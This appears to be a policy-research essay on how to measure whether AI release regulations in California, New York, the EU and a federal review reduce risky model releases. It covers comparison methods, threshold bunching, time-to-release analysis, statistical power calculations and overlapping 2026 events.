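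Researchers can't read the federal framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued to obtain it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026). Most ways of estimating the rule's effect begin by separating the models it covers from those it doesn't, and outsiders can't do that reliably without the framework's definition of a covered model.

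### Comparing markets and dates

GovAI measured the delay between models' release in the United States and their release in Europe. Researchers studying a new rule could compare that delay before and after the rule took effect, and check whether the delayed models were the risky ones.

The comparison would still not detect any response that was the same in both markets. If a European rule added 30 days of work to a launch and the developer released the model everywhere on the same day, everyone would wait 30 days longer, but the gap between the European and American release dates would stay at zero.

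A rule can also affect developers it doesn't cover. Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that some experts thought global demand for GLM-5.2 had increased because Washington restricted Anthropic's models and OpenAI staggered GPT-5.6. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, five Democratic senators later warned that companies might turn to Chinese models if access to American ones seemed unreliable. If the experts and senators are right, Chinese developers are a poor comparison group for American ones, because American policy changes their sales too. But neither article has sales data showing this, and GLM-5.2 cost about a sixth as much as leading American models, which could also explain the demand.

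Researchers could instead use the rules' different start dates. California's law started in January 2026, European enforcement in August, and New York's law will start in January 2027. A fall in risky releases after each date would be harder to dismiss as coincidence than a single fall. However, frontier developers generally launch models across the United States, so New Yorkers already receive models that California's law covers. When New York's law begins, the developers it mainly targets will have spent a year under a similar law, so there may be little change to detect.

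It is also misleading to compare developers that have just come under a rule with developers already under one. If the earlier group is still improving its safeguards in response to its own rule, the newer group's progress looks small by comparison, and the new rule seems weaker than it is.

Developers may also rush to release models before a rule takes effect. If they planned 10 releases in the six months before the rule and 10 in the six months after, but bring two forward, the counts become 12 and 8. That is an apparent fall of four, even though all 20 models are released.

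### Models just under a limit

If developers avoid a rule by staying below its threshold, there should be more models just under the threshold, and fewer just over it, than the pattern further away would predict. Researchers can measure the excess by fitting a smooth curve to the counts on both sides. Studies of merger prices used this method with thousands of deals.

A cluster of frontier models might contain only three models. Estimates of training compute are also too rough to show which side of a threshold many models fall on. If an estimate of 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations could be wrong by a factor of two, the true figure might be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.8 × 10²⁵, a range that includes Europe's threshold. Clusters can also form for reasons unrelated to the rules, such as several companies renting similar amounts of hardware for similar periods.

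California's revenue limit is even less useful for a comparison. Few companies are likely to train a frontier model while earning close to $500 million, and a company near the limit would have to give up sales to stay below it. With the federal cyber benchmark, by contrast, outsiders can't see the limit, but developers may be able to aim just below it because they can ask officials whether a model they are building will qualify.

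Even a clear cluster of models near the threshold would be evidence only of avoidance. Researchers would still have to test those models to find out whether they were as dangerous as the ones developers would otherwise have released. Models that developers gave up on altogether would not appear in the cluster.

### Waiting times, including models still waiting

Time-to-release analysis measures how long a developer takes to release a model after finishing it. Models that are still unreleased stay in the data, with their wait so far recorded as a minimum. Medical researchers record survival times the same way for patients who are still alive at the end of a trial.

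Leaving out unreleased models can hide the whole effect of a rule. Suppose developers finish 10 models before a rule takes effect and release each one after 60 days. Afterwards they finish another 10, release six after 60 days, and still haven't released the other four after 200 days. The average wait among released models is 60 days in both periods, but the share of finished models released within 200 days falls from 100% to 60%.

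For the four missing models, researchers need to record cancellation separately from delay, because a cancelled model is no longer awaiting release. Press accounts disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed or abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, and with so few models, classifying one differently could change the result. The starting date is also disputable because developers keep adjusting a model after its main training. A company under pressure to look fast could shorten the measured wait by declaring the model finished later. Repeating a fixed outside capability test during development would make the starting date harder to shift, but only if developers allowed the testing.

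### What each explanation predicts

Each row below gives the pattern expected if a rule had only that row's effect, compared with what developers would have done in the same years without the rule.

| Effect of the rule | Total releases | Risky releases | Safeguards on released models | Delay | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | Same | Same | None | Same |
| Developers abandon risky models | Fewer | Fewer | Better on average, though no model improves | None for the others | Same or less |
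| Developers improve safeguards | Same | Fewer | Better on the same models | Some, while they do the work | Longer before release |
| Developers only wait | Same in the long run | Same in the long run | Same | Longer | Longer before release |
| Developers switch to equally risky models outside the rule | Same | Same | Same or worse | Little | Same |
| Developers keep risky models for themselves | Fewer | Fewer | Better on average, though no model improves | Indefinite for those models | More |
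| Developers abandon safe models | Fewer | Same | Same or worse on average | None for the others | Same or less |

Researchers can't tell from counts of total and risky releases whether developers have abandoned risky models or are still using them internally. Data on internal use would help them tell, but this is the measure on which outsiders have the least data. The two counts would also be the same whether a rule had no effect or developers switched to equally risky models that the rule doesn't cover. To tell those cases apart, researchers would need evidence of the switch, such as models clustering below a threshold or a move to open weights.

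The average strength of safeguards across released models is also misleading. If developers withdraw the three models with the weakest safeguards, the average rises even if no model's safeguards have improved. Testing each model before and after review would separate improvements to individual models from changes in which models are released.

A delay can also look like a reduction in the first year. If developers released 20 models a year at even intervals and a rule postponed each release by 30 days, one or two would slip into the following year. The first year's total would fall, but later totals would return to 20.

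### How many years of data?

Even if a rule cut risky releases from 10 a year to 5, it would take a long time to distinguish the fall from chance. The usual starting point is a Poisson distribution, which describes the number of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. If the average is 10 a year, some years will have 7 releases and others 13, even though the underlying rate hasn't changed.

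The square root of a Poisson count is convenient because its standard deviation is about one half at any reasonably large average. Over *T* years on each side of the rule, the expected counts are 10*T* and 5*T*. The difference between their square roots is

√(10*T*) − √(5*T*) ≈ 0.926 × √*T*

and the standard deviation of that difference is √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.707. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations. Solving for *T* gives

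*T* = 2.80² ÷ [2 × (√10 − √5)²] ≈ 4.6 years

on each side, or more than nine years in total. With one year on each side, the chance of detecting the fall is only about 26%.

| Risky releases a year, without and with the rule | Years needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 2.3 |
| 10 and 2 | 1.3 |
| 10 and 5 | 4.6 |
| 10 and 8 | 35 |
| 5 and 2.5 | 9.1 |

For California's law, 4.6 years of data from after the law would run until the summer of 2030. An equally long period before the law would have to begin in mid-2021, nearly two years before GPT-4. Developers were not then releasing 10 models a year that could contribute to severe harm, so there isn't enough earlier data for the comparison.

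The calculation also underestimates how many years of data researchers would need. Developers often release several models together, so releases aren't independent. If that doubled the variance of the counts, researchers would need twice as many years.

Delay is much easier to detect than a drop in risky releases. Suppose waits before release vary with a standard deviation of 30 days and a rule adds 30 days to the average. A study would then need about 16 models on each side for the same statistical power, which is less than a year of data if developers finish 20 models a year. Researchers could show that a rule slows releases several years before they could tell whether it halves the number of risky ones. An early evaluation might therefore find a delay and no reduction in risky releases only because delay is easier to measure.

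Researchers could learn more from the same models by using test scores instead of a yes-or-no label. If a safeguard's failure rate on dangerous requests fell from 30% to 5%, the scores would show the improvement even if both versions counted as risky. To compare scores over time, researchers need a test that developers can't train on. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one possible test, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI has kept private and already run on roughly 30 frontier models. It covers only chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, but Scale could repeat it on each new model.

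### Too many causes in 2026

More data wouldn't separate a rule's effect from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time, and a great deal else changed in 2026. Cyber capability rose sharply, which could hide a rule's benefit. The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents made developers more cautious, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. A researcher who credited those pauses to a law would exaggerate its effect, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

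The rules also overlap, since California's law, the federal review and European enforcement all began within eight months. The senators suspected that American developers were "overcorrecting" in response to the federal process. If they were, a change in safeguards after August might reflect fear of federal officials more than fear of European fines.

The causes of any change will be harder to separate in January 2027. New York's law takes effect one day after the White House accord's deadline for hiring an external auditor, and the accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January, as CNA reported. Either the law or the accord could explain an improvement in safeguards that winter. So could the voluntary guidance that CAISSI and two other agencies published in October. That guidance advises developers to start or resume training and deployment only if senior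 leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Comparing safeguards against different dangers in the same model would remove some of these influences. The federal benchmark measures only cyber capability, so if federal review improves safeguards, those against cyberattacks should improve more than those against biological weapons. General public pressure should affect both. But the attack on Hugging Face gave developers a separate reason to improve cyber safeguards only weeks before officials finished the framework, so a larger improvement in those safeguards could be due to either the review or the attack.

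### Learning from one release at a time

With so few models and so many overlapping causes, detailed records of individual releases may be more useful than averages. Before review, a developer could give the reviewer or an independent body a dated release plan listing the version, launch date, customers, safeguards and the test results that would change the decision. Reviewers would then record what they found, what they required and why. Afterwards, researchers could compare the plan with what the developer released and trace each difference to a finding, a requirement or some other cause.

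Such records would have resolved much of the uncertainty about GPT-5.6. A plan from early June would show whether OpenAI had intended a limited preview anyway, and a written decision would show how many of the later changes concerned safeguards. The decision should also record whether anyone acted on the test results, because nobody is legally required to listen to CAISI, as Transformer notes.

When several testers examine the same model, the order of events helps show whether a government tester's report led to a fix. Suppose a government tester reports a jailbreak on Monday and the developer blocks it on Wednesday. If a private tester had reported the same jailbreak the week before, the developer was probably already fixing it when the government's report arrived.

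Suppose that reviewers examine 12 models and require stronger safeguards on five, and that two of the five developers had already planned the same safeguards. If the records rule out other causes, review changed the other three releases. It also changed those two if their developers planned the safeguards only because they expected reviewers to require them. Researchers could report that review changed three to five of the 12 releases, then retest those models to see whether the changes made them safer.

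Developers could manipulate the plans by naming an unrealistic launch date to make review look slow, or by leaving out a safeguard and "adding" it later to look cooperative. Researchers should check plans against records that are harder to fake, such as bookings of computing capacity and instructions to sales staff. Plans written just before review would also omit any capability that a developer had dropped months earlier for fear of a refusal. A plan from the start of training might include it, though developers change their plans for many ordinary reasons in the months between.

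Officials have some reason to keep these records secret at first, because a detailed account of a jailbreak would help attackers. In a story that América TeVé carried in Spanish, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that officials should still explain and justify such decisions to the public. Officials could let independent researchers read the files in confidence, then publish the files later. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 within three months, so a one-year delay would often be enough, although a jailbreak that still worked on a successor would have to stay secret longer.
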